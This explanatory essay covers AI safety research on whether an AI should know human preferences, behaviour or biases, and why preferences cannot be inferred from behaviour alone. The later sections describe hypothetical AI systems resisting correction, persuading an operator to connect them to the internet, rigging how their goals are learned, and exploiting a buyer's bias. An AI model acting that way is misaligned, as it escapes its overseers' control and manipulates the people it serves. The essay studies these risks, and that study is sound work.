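# What an AI should know about human preferences, policies and irrationalities for safe behaviour

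## What are preferences, policies and irrationalities?

An AI system can know what people want, what they do, and how their actions fall short of what they want. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, call these preferences, policies and irrationalities. A film recommender or a general-purpose assistant needs some of this knowledge to be useful, but the same knowledge can help a system work against the people it describes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argued that preferences are the safest of the three for an AI to know and irrationalities the most dangerous. Their terms come from economics and machine learning, and some differ from everyday usage. "Knowing", for instance, means only that a system holds information in a form that affects its choices.

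### Reward function, planner and policy

Ana wants to be asleep by eleven on weekdays. In the evening she watches a series on an app that starts the next episode automatically. Whenever it does, she gives in, so she watches until one.

Ana values a night's sleep more than further episodes. Researchers write a person's preferences as a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person values more. Ana's policy, π, is the full description of what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Her watching until 1 a.m. is only a sample of π, which also covers what she would do if the app stopped and waited for her to press a button. The planner, p, is whatever turns her preferences into behaviour, including its habits, biases and limits. Ana's tendency to give in when an episode starts by itself is part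 of p.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the relation in one line:

π = p(R)

The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality as the deviation of p from a perfectly rational planner, which would always serve the person's preferences.

Suppose Ana's evening is simplified to two possible situations at five to eleven. Either the next episode starts by itself, or the screen is still and she would have to press a button to go on. In both situations she can watch or switch off, and R gives 1 to switching off and 0 to watching. Given this R, a perfectly rational planner returns "switch off" for both. Ana's planner returns "watch" when the episode starts by itself and "switch off" when the screen is still, so her irrationality is one wrong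 entry. The planner also determines what she would do if she wanted something else. On holiday, when she would rather stay up, it returns "watch" for both situations. So when an episode starts by itself, Ana watches it on a Tuesday as she does on holiday, even though she wants to stay up only on holiday.

Now suppose the app has only R, which includes the information that Ana values being asleep by eleven. It can suggest a shorter programme or offer to stop at 10:45, but it has no information about what keeps her up. If its makers built it to increase viewing, it would have to find something she values enough to watch, perhaps earlier in the evening.

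An app that had only p could start an episode at every opportunity, because Ana doesn't switch off an episode once it is running, whether or not she wants to watch it. The app would have no information about whether she was glad to have watched any of them.

If the app knew only π, it could predict that Ana will keep watching after an automatic start and stop at a still screen, and it could use that to bring about either kind of night. But π does not show which night is better for her. A woman who loved late television and could not be bothered to press buttons would have the same policy as Ana in these two situations, but with different preferences and no irrationality.

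Gorman and Armstrong often use p as shorthand for the irrationalities. Strictly, the planner p also contains everything Ana does sensibly, such as going to bed when the screen is still.

A reward function is already a simplification of what someone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person rates one thing above another. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She may also prefer one box of Christmas ornaments to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A reward function can't represent either case because it uses numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and their order can't form a cycle. People's tastes also change with age and experience, while the R in π = p(R) is fixed.

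### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists use two sources of evidence about what people want. Stated preferences are what people report when asked. Revealed preferences are those that would explain people's choices if they chose rationally. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far. Companies also choose between these two kinds of evidence. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how customers would rate films, relied on stated preferences. Gorman and Armstrong recall that Netflix later found revealed preferences more useful for its business and based its recommendations on engagement, and eventually on whether subscribers stayed.

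In Ana's case the two sources conflict. When asked at noon, she says she wants to be asleep by eleven. Going by her viewing record, her preferred bedtime is one.

There are good reasons to distrust what people report. Answering a question is itself behaviour, and a wish for privacy or status may influence it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy noted in an earlier edition of its entry. An answer also commits the person to nothing. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. They may still have wanted to, although a traditional economist would conclude that they never much did. The same paper cites figures on American smokers, 70% of whom said they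 wanted to quit, while 41% had stopped for a day or more in the previous year and then failed. Quitting for a day is unpleasant, so those failed attempts are evidence from behaviour that many of the smokers meant what they said.

Choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want, because they shift with details that ought not to matter. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the share was between 86% and 96%. It is far more plausible that many employees accepted the default, as Ana does when the next episode starts, than that a change in the paperwork altered what half the staff or more wanted.

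Timing can also reverse a choice. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which a person counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. To apply their numbers to Ana's evening, suppose that by switching off she loses 4 units of enjoyment tonight and gains 6 units of well-being tomorrow. At noon both are in the future, so she halves both, and switching off is better by 3 − 2 = 1. At eleven the loss is immediate and counts in full while the gain is still halved, so switching off is worse by 4 − 3 = 1. Her plan at noon and her act at eleven are both choices, but they reveal opposite preferences, and observing her for longer would only produce more choices of both kinds.

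Somebody therefore has to decide which of the two reflects what Ana wants. That requires a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot supply it. One might assume that plans made in advance count for more than impulses. That seems right for Ana, but it would be wrong for someone who names an early bedtime at noon because her doctor recommended it and who enjoys her late nights without regret. Beshears and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, such as giving more weight to experienced choosers and making people choose without a default. When one firm required new employees to decide for themselves, the enrolment rate was between the rates under the two defaults, somewhat closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. The researchers consider none of these methods ideal and recommend using them together. They would also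 give some weight to what people say they want, since it would be strange to work out a person's preferences without considering her own view.

Philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only patterns in actual or potential choices. On that view, Ana prefers to watch until one, at least when episodes start by themselves, and the distinction between R and p has little use. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which may or may not lead to the matching action. Gorman and Armstrong's question makes sense only if what a person wants can differ from what she does, so it requires something closer to the mentalist view. Even then, preferences are an imperfect guide to a person's welfare, because people also choose out of concern for others or commitment to a tradition or moral idea. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the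 word has two senses, and that welfare economists are deadlocked because they have failed to separate them.

### Noise, bias and limited reasoning

How much the gap between what people want and what they do matters to an observer depends on the kind of error that causes it. Some errors are noise, as when Ana aims to switch off at eleven but misjudges the time. She would be too late on some nights and too early on others, and her average over a month would be close to eleven. Beshears and colleagues make the same point about whole populations. If people's choices equal the best choice plus errors that average about zero, the average choice still carries information about what people want.

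Automatic starts push Ana in only one direction, so her average is one o'clock over a month and still one o'clock over a year. This kind of error is a systematic bias, and an observer who mistakes it for noise grows more confident in the wrong answer with every night of data. In a survey, employees on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, and Beshears and colleagues suspect that such an error leads people to put retirement savings into those shares. Mindermann and Armstrong list time-inconsistency (such as the reversal between noon and eleven) and loss aversion (weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain) among hundreds of known biases.

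People also fall short of perfect rationality because they run out of time, memory, attention or knowledge. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has a clear picture of his circumstances, a stable order of preferences and the skill to compute which action serves them best. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has the information and computing power that living creatures have. In one of his examples, a man selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. He may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he looks for one that is good enough. In another example, from chess, Simon's rough estimate is that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a player who looks only for clearly won positions can examine fewer than 100 of them.

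This is called bounded rationality, which The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) defines as rational choice that takes into account the chooser's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. The term has spread well beyond economics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of accounts of how people do decide and how they should. The concept is a little hard to reconcile with Gorman and Armstrong's definition. The seller who takes $16,000 today and misses a buyer who would have paid $25,000 next week is irrational in their sense, because he departs from the perfect planner, but few people would call him foolish. An AI that knows about people's "irrationalities" may therefore know about ordinary human limits as well as weaknesses like Ana's.

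Machine learning's approach to finding R is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A system that has inferred what a person is trying to achieve can in principle do the task better than she does, or do it in new surroundings, whereas a system that only copied her behaviour would repeat her mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early methods for the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal, and found that even then a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. If a system assumes that Ana's behaviour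 is optimal, it will conclude that she values late episodes above sleep. Avoiding that conclusion takes some knowledge of her planner, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone cannot show how to divide a policy between planner and reward.

### Two kinds of AI

Gorman and Armstrong call an AI aligned if it aims to maximise R for all humans. They consider two kinds of system that do not yet have this aim, or never will.

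A constrained AI is an unaligned system with limited power. Its makers may have restricted its inputs and outputs, it may be one agent among many in an economy, as companies are today, or it may simply not be very capable. The standard example is a recommender that can only choose videos. Ana's app would be a constrained AI if its makers had set it to maximise minutes watched, a goal that takes no account of when she sleeps. The worry is that knowledge of people lets such a system achieve more within its limits and might help it get round them.

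An aligned AI in development is a system that is meant to serve human preferences but has not finished learning them. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that programmers could write down every normative assumption in advance, since people rarely notice the ones they rely on. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, let the system learn from human behaviour, look at what it does, and revise. Until that process ends, the system acts on a partly wrong account of what people want. An assistant built for Ana might at this stage treat her late viewing as her wish and rearrange her mornings around it. If it had little power, it would be a nuisance that its makers could correct. A powerful system might resist correction, because changing its goals would interfere with achieving its current ones.

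We can hardly withhold all facts about people from either kind of system. A recommender learns from what its users watch, and an assistant has to find out what people prefer in order to serve their preferences. The three kinds of knowledge are also connected. Preferences help to produce behaviour, so an AI that learns what Ana wants can already guess much of what she will do. If an AI is going to know something about people, which kind of knowledge is safest, and can it have one kind without the others?

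## Can preferences be worked out from behaviour alone?

Suppose an AI knew Ana's whole policy and could predict her every action. It would learn nothing more by watching her. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that it still could not work out what she wants from the policy alone. Many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same policy, and some of those reward functions are the opposite of her real one.

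They call each pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π a decomposition of the policy. Their setting makes inference easier than it would be in practice. The person chooses from a finite list of actions in each state, every action in every state has a reward between −1 and 1, and the observer knows exactly how actions change the world. If inference fails here, a shortage of data is not the cause. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described almost the same task, which he called the easy goal inference problem. It asks for any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any series of observations. He thought even this problem was wide open.

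### Any reward function fits any policy

Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Someone could claim that Ana cares only about collecting stamps, and that whatever she cares about, she watches when an episode starts by itself and switches off when the screen is still. No observation of her evenings would contradict this claim.

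A planner that ignores the reward function in this way is an indifferent planner. The simplest reward function to pair with it is zero everywhere, which means Ana wants nothing. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It reproduces Ana's policy if the reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and reproduces her policy if the reward function is −R_π. Mindermann and Armstrong call these three decompositions degenerate. Each one restates Ana's policy in terms of wants without adding any information about her.

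The negative of Ana's true reward function also fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If Ana's true pair is (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well, because −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

| Planner | What Ana wants, on this account | What an assistant serving that want would do |
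|---|---|---|
| Her own, which gives in to automatic starts | To switch off in both situations | Help her switch off in both |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Have no reason to do anything |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | Protect both habits |
| Anti-greedy | To do the opposite of what she does | Stop episodes that start by themselves, and keep her watching at a still screen |
| Her own with the sign reversed | To watch in both situations | Keep her up in both |

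An observer who knows only what Ana does has no reason to choose one row over another. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. Multiplying every reward by two changes nothing about what a person prefers, so that case is harmless. A less obvious case comes from counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function has |S| × |A| unknown numbers, but a policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. For Ana's two situations and two actions, that is four unknowns and two known values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the freedom this leaves. Pick any number h(s) for each state s, and let γ be the factor by which the person discounts the next step. Then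 the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

yields the same behaviour as r, where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that action a may lead to. The person collects h on arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving, so every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same total.

An assistant that maximised r′ in Ana's present surroundings would still do the right thing. It could go wrong if those surroundings changed, because r′ depends on where actions led before the change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can fit the observed policy perfectly and still predict wrongly what people would do under new conditions. The further ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described is worse, because it can mislead an assistant even in the surroundings where it observed Ana, and observing her in other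 surroundings may not help.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

The harm from optimising the wrong reward function can be measured as regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a robot whose reward signal may be false. If the signal is high when the robot stands in the shower, it may be faulty there, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the signal for cakes may be the faulty one. They proved that without some assumption about the fault, every policy risks at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Mindermann and Armstrong applied the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a distorted signal of what people want.

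The proof needs only a reward function and its negative. Suppose that under R the best policy would earn 10 and the worst 0, and that the assistant's policy earns 7. Its regret is 3. Under −R the best attainable total is 0 and the assistant earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, the gap between best and worst, and at least one of them must therefore be 5 or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the general statement:

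max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The most cautious assistant would aim for 5 and lose 5 either way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar case in which either of two states might be the valuable one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, no strategy has a better worst case than alternating between the two states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

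The bound is weaker than it may sound. It covers the worst case among all possible reward functions, including one on which Ana wants to be as tired as possible, and it doesn't estimate how likely a large loss is. We can avoid the bound by ruling out some of those reward functions as absurd, but that requires an assumption about what people want. The result is also not very new. A conference reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's draft found it very close to the earlier theorem, and so advised them to put less emphasis on it and more on their argument about simplicity.

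### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about Mindermann and Armstrong's result, offers a comparison with physics. In one theory, tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, and simplicity is the main reason for rejecting it. A physicist who believed in the angels would still make all the right predictions. An assistant that chose the wrong row of Ana's table would also predict her behaviour perfectly, but it would keep her up all night because it had her preferences wrong.

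Much therefore depends on whether simplicity picks out the right decomposition. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function also yields the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate decompositions are only slightly more complex than the policy. Adding an instruction to ignore the reward turns a program for the policy π into the indifferent planner. The greedy decomposition adds a loop that finds the highest-scoring action and a reward function that gives a score of 1 to whatever π does.

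Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits and the greedy decomposition adds 100. If a realistic account of the person's wants and weaknesses adds 10,000 bits, the razor favours the greedy account, on which she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does. It would favour the realistic account if that added only 50 bits. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum, and they conjecture that the realistic one is further away.

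The proof also requires a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which turning any decomposition into a degenerate one, or into its mirror image, never lengthens the shortest program by more than a fixed constant c. The degenerate decompositions then lie within c of the minimum, but in other languages they may not. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for Ana's true planner and reward function, while every other pair needs an enormous program. The razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have not settled what makes a language reasonable.

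The size of the constant c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so 30 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a billion. The same reviewer complained that the draft gave no upper limit for c and relied on a strong assumption about the complexity of realistic decompositions. After reading the reply, the reviewer found the explanation of that assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

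Mindermann and Armstrong's case for the conjecture rests on how much detail a realistic decomposition must contain. People bid more for goods after hearing a high number, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call the anchoring bias. A full account of the planner must give the strength of this bias for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also differ in what they judge to be rational. In a 1984 study that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, from 1974, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of Ana's policy would therefore contain information that is not in the policy, about whoever made the decomposition, such as the culture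 they grew up in. Philosophers and economists have also long failed to find a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour. This is further evidence for the conjecture, though we would expect the same failure if a simple rule existed but was hard to find.

A reader of *Learning human preferences*, an online essay on the same problem, objected that dividing a program into parts often makes it shorter. A hockey game is easier to describe if each team's goal is kept separate from its tactics, because only the goal has to change when the teams change ends. Perhaps the shortest program for a human policy would also keep preferences separate from the methods used to satisfy them. The author replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but agreed that the question was worth testing experimentally. If the objector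 is right, the conjecture fails and a realistic account might be simpler than the degenerate ones.

It would still do little to rule out the mirror image, because adding two minus signs adds a few bits at most. Engineers already write the same program either way, with a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. This part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. But Mindermann and Armstrong's appendix describes a planner that avoids this by reading the reward function's code, finding π in it and running π once. Demanding a short reward function would not help either, because the shortest is zero. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long would exclude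 all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half.

### A chocolate auction

The mirror image and the degenerate planners are artificial, but the same ambiguity arises between two ordinary people. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagined a buyer bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The buyer's best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them, so the bids should be good evidence of value. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

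Suppose Maya values a bar of milk chocolate at 8 and a bar of dark at 5, and descriptions don't affect her bids, so she bids 8 and 5. Tom values milk at 5 and dark at 8, but the word "sweet" adds 3 to any bid he makes and "sour" subtracts 3. He bids 5 + 3 = 8 for milk and 8 − 3 = 5 for dark. An assistant choosing a present for each of them would see identical bids and buy milk for both, so Tom would get a bar worth 5 to him instead of one worth 8.

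Repeating the auction without the descriptions distinguishes Maya from Tom, because Maya still bids 8 for milk and 5 for dark, while Tom now bids 5 for milk and 8 for dark. But it doesn't show what Tom wants, because someone with different preferences could make the same bids. Lena also values plain milk at 5 and plain dark at 8, but she values any chocolate 3 more when someone calls it sweet and 3 less when someone calls it sour, because the description changes how much she enjoys it. Her bids match Tom's both with and without the descriptions. An assistant should protect Tom from the word "sweet", because it makes him overpay, but should print it on the wrapper for Lena, because her higher bid reflects how much more she enjoys the chocolate.

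A further experiment could let Lena and Tom choose the description. Lena might pay a little to have her bar called sweet, and Tom, if he knows his weakness, might pay to have the auctioneer say nothing. We would find that convincing, but only because we assume that people want to keep their money, that they are fairly good at keeping it, and that someone who knows about a bias would like to be rid of it. Armstrong makes this point about a buyer who may choose which number to hear before bidding. Without such assumptions, each new result just adds an entry to the policy, and the first theorem still applies to the longer policy. We could always say that Tom is perfectly rational and enjoys paying for silence. Armstrong expects this kind of explanation to compare better with its rivals as the experiments multiply, since "people are fully rational" stays short while a list of biases grows.

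### How much information is missing

Armstrong's conclusion is that preferences and biases together carry more information than behaviour does. Entropy, written H, makes this exact. It measures an observer's uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Since π = p(R), anyone who knows R and p knows π, and learning π would add nothing. The uncertainty about all three is thus the same as the uncertainty about R and p alone. One can also count it by starting from the policy and adding whatever doubt about R and p is left over:

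H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π)

The last term is never negative. It is above zero whenever the observer considers more than one pair possible for some policy that might occur.

Suppose an observer thinks a buyer is equally likely to prefer milk or dark, at the values above, and equally likely to have Tom's bias or no bias. There are then four possible kinds of buyer.

| | No bias | Tom's bias |
|---|---|---|
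| Prefers milk | Bids 8 for milk, 5 for dark | Bids 11 for milk, 2 for dark |
| Prefers dark | Bids 5 for milk, 8 for dark | Bids 8 for milk, 5 for dark |

Four equally likely kinds of buyer give H(R, p) = 2 bits. They produce only three patterns of bids, one with probability ½ and the other two with probability ¼ each, so H(π) = 1.5 bits. The missing half bit comes from the buyers who bid 8 and 5. They turn up half of the time, and each leaves the observer with one bit of uncertainty about whether the buyer is a Maya or a Tom.

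The pair carries more information than the policy, but preferences alone can carry less. In this example, they amount to 1 bit. So even if an AI needs to learn only a little about what a person wants, it may be unable to infer it from a much larger record of behaviour.

The observer can fill the gap with a normative assumption. If they assume that words never influence anyone, they will conclude that everyone who bids 8 and 5 must love milk chocolate. The assumption is wrong about Tom, but his bids under the auctioneer's descriptions would never reveal the error.

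### Where the assumptions could come from

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. In a classic demonstration of anchoring, people consider the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and then name the price they would really pay. The digits influence that price. *Three anchorings* observes that almost everyone regards this as a bias, and nobody argues that people simply value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people read each other. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, they infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. The reply is logically sound, but it also makes the problem look less hopeless, because it implies that billions of people already hold the missing assumptions.

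Many of them also exist in print. Programmers could give an AI a library of psychology research and have it treat the contents as roughly true, which would be a normative assumption, but a very short one. This would work only if the system had grounded knowledge, meaning it could connect words such as "bias" and "regret" with the things in people's lives they refer to. The decision to believe the library also has to come from outside the system. To a system with no assumptions at all, Ana's remark that she wishes she had gone to bed is one more action in her policy, like pressing a button, and the indifferent planner accounts for it just as well. The same is true of everything psychologists have written. Once the system takes such remarks as evidence about wants, the conditions of the theorem no longer hold, and experiments are needed to find out how much the system can then learn about preferences.

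Another proposal is to examine how the person reasons internally. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob is betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could tell them apart by reading the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

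Reading the code reveals the preferences only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and neurons have no such labels. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access to a mind. Black-box access gives its inputs and outputs, which amount to its policy. White-box access adds the inner workings. Structured white-box access adds labels for which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. According to the essay, simplicity helps a good deal in inferring the white box from the black box, but not in attaching the labels. One can always label nearly the whole brain "action selector" and leave the preferences empty, as with the indifferent planner. Steven Byrnes, in a comment to Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a further function that takes the model and returns the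 beliefs, preferences and biases.

Looking at an agent's internal structure can still narrow the choice once someone has specified what to look for. *Anchoring vs Taste* describes two agents that behave identically. Both pay more for chocolate if it contains nuts, and both pay more after watching a film in which somebody buys chocolate for £100 than after one in which somebody buys it for a penny. In the human-like agent, the information about nuts affects the price through an internal model, while the film affects the price without passing through that model. If only influences that pass through the model count as preferences, the effect of the nuts is a taste and the effect of the film is a bias. In the other agent the two routes are swapped, so the same rule makes the film's effect a taste and the nuts' effect a bias. *Learning human preferences* suggests further rules, such as that preferences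 change more slowly than beliefs. A few such rules may be enough for an AI to find the rest if the parts of the mind are fairly distinct, but if wants, beliefs and biases are thoroughly entangled, even a long list of examples may not separate them. Nobody yet knows which is the case for people.

Another conference reviewer objected that existing inverse reinforcement learning methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward, and that the paper contained no experiment with people. Christiano agrees about narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a crude model of error is nearly right. He doubts that the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company. For those tasks, he writes, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because an AI would be useful mainly if it made better decisions than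 people do, and to do that it has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard.

This makes it hard to give an AI one kind of knowledge without the others. To learn a person's preferences from her behaviour, an AI needs at least a rough account of her irrationalities, and Gorman and Armstrong consider that knowledge the most dangerous.

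## Which of the three is it safest for an AI to know?

Gorman and Armstrong hold that, everything else being equal, it is safest for both a constrained AI and an aligned AI in development to know as much as possible about human preferences (R) and as little as possible about human policy (π) and irrationalities (p). They add that a constrained AI should know more about R than about π, and more about π than about p, and that the worst case is a constrained AI that knows only p. They do not rank π against p for an aligned AI in development.

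### Trade and exploitation

They prefer R to p because an AI that knows only R "can (and must) offer a decent trade" to get its way, while one that knows only p can influence people only by exploiting them.

Tom, the chocolate buyer, values a dark bar at 8 and a milk bar at 5, but he will pay 3 more for any bar the seller calls sweet. Suppose an AI runs a shop for profit, and each bar costs it 4. If the AI knows only Tom's preferences, it has to offer him a bar worth more to him than its price. If it sells him a dark bar for 6, he and the shop each gain 2. If the AI knows only his weakness, it can't tell which bar he would enjoy, so it calls every bar sweet. Tom might then pay 7 for a milk bar worth 5 to him, so he loses 2 and the shop gains 3.

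Tom may gain very little from the trade. An AI that knows he values a dark bar at exactly 8 can charge 7.99 and keep nearly all of the gain. The argument guarantees only that the AI's offer will leave him no worse off, and even this depends on Tom judging the offer correctly. If the manufacturer has already printed "sweet" on the wrapper, he may overpay although the AI knows nothing about his weakness.

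### Power before alignment

Knowledge of π makes an AI more powerful in general. If it can predict how people would react to each possible action, it can choose the one that produces the reaction it needs. Gorman and Armstrong expect that a constrained AI could use these predictions to remove its constraints. For example, a system that can only send text might find a message that would persuade its operator to connect it to the internet.

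The danger with an AI in development is that it becomes powerful before it is aligned. Learning R brings it closer to alignment, but also lets it infer much of π. Gorman and Armstrong therefore want such a system to learn preferences before it becomes powerful. In the worst situation they describe, irrationalities are easy to exploit, policy is easy to deduce from preferences, and preferences are hard to deduce from policy. The AI would then gain a lot of power before it was even roughly aligned. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem suggests that people's preferences are hard to deduce from their policy.

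A system that became powerful at this stage might interfere with the rest of its training. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the problem to a conflict between following current values and learning future ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate how people select its values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this happens. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so it brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

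Suppose the parents agree on a career, but the child does not know which. Whichever parent it asks, it learns a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this uninfluenceable learning. Now suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother and collects a reward of 10 instead of 1. This learning process is riggable, and it hardly counts as learning, because the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.

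In a third version, the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the child can't push the result in either direction on average. This version differs from the riggable one only because the child doesn't know the part of its parents' policy that determines what they would say. Armstrong and colleagues do not connect the example with the danger of knowing π, but we think it supports Gorman and Armstrong's claim, because the better an unfinished AI can predict its teachers, the more it can choose what they teach it.

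An agent that is ignorant of its teachers can still have an incentive to manipulate. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Its chance of getting either reward stays at one half. But after a swap it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning, so the agent swaps.

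Riggable learning has worse effects, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it is considering just to push the learning towards one of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Gorman and Armstrong mention other work on keeping systems open to correction, but consider the methods hard to implement.

### What an AI can deduce

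No AI can keep the three kinds of knowledge fully apart, because some of them follow from others.

| What the AI knows | What it can deduce | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| R and p | All of π | None, since π = p(R) |
| R | Much of π | Only as far as people act on what they want |
| p and π | R, by assumption | Fails if two reward functions lead to the same policy |
| R and π | Where the person's actions fall short of her preferences | Does not show what she would do if she wanted something else |
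| π | Neither R nor p | Needs normative assumptions |

The first row shows why Gorman and Armstrong worry about an AI that learns irrationalities early. Once it knows p, it can't learn R without also learning π. If Ana's app already knows how her planner works, then learning that she wants to be asleep by eleven also lets it work out what she will do in every situation. An app without p would learn her wish but could only guess what she will do. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that an AI learn preferences directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then deducing preferences from their behaviour.

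It is an assumption that the reward R can be deduced from the planner p and the policy π. Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem shows that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, at least one reward function connects the two, but not that only one does. For example, a smoker may be so addicted that he smokes whether or not he wants to. His planner produces the same behaviour whether he wants to smoke or to quit, so an observer who knew his planner and all of that behaviour could not tell which he wanted.

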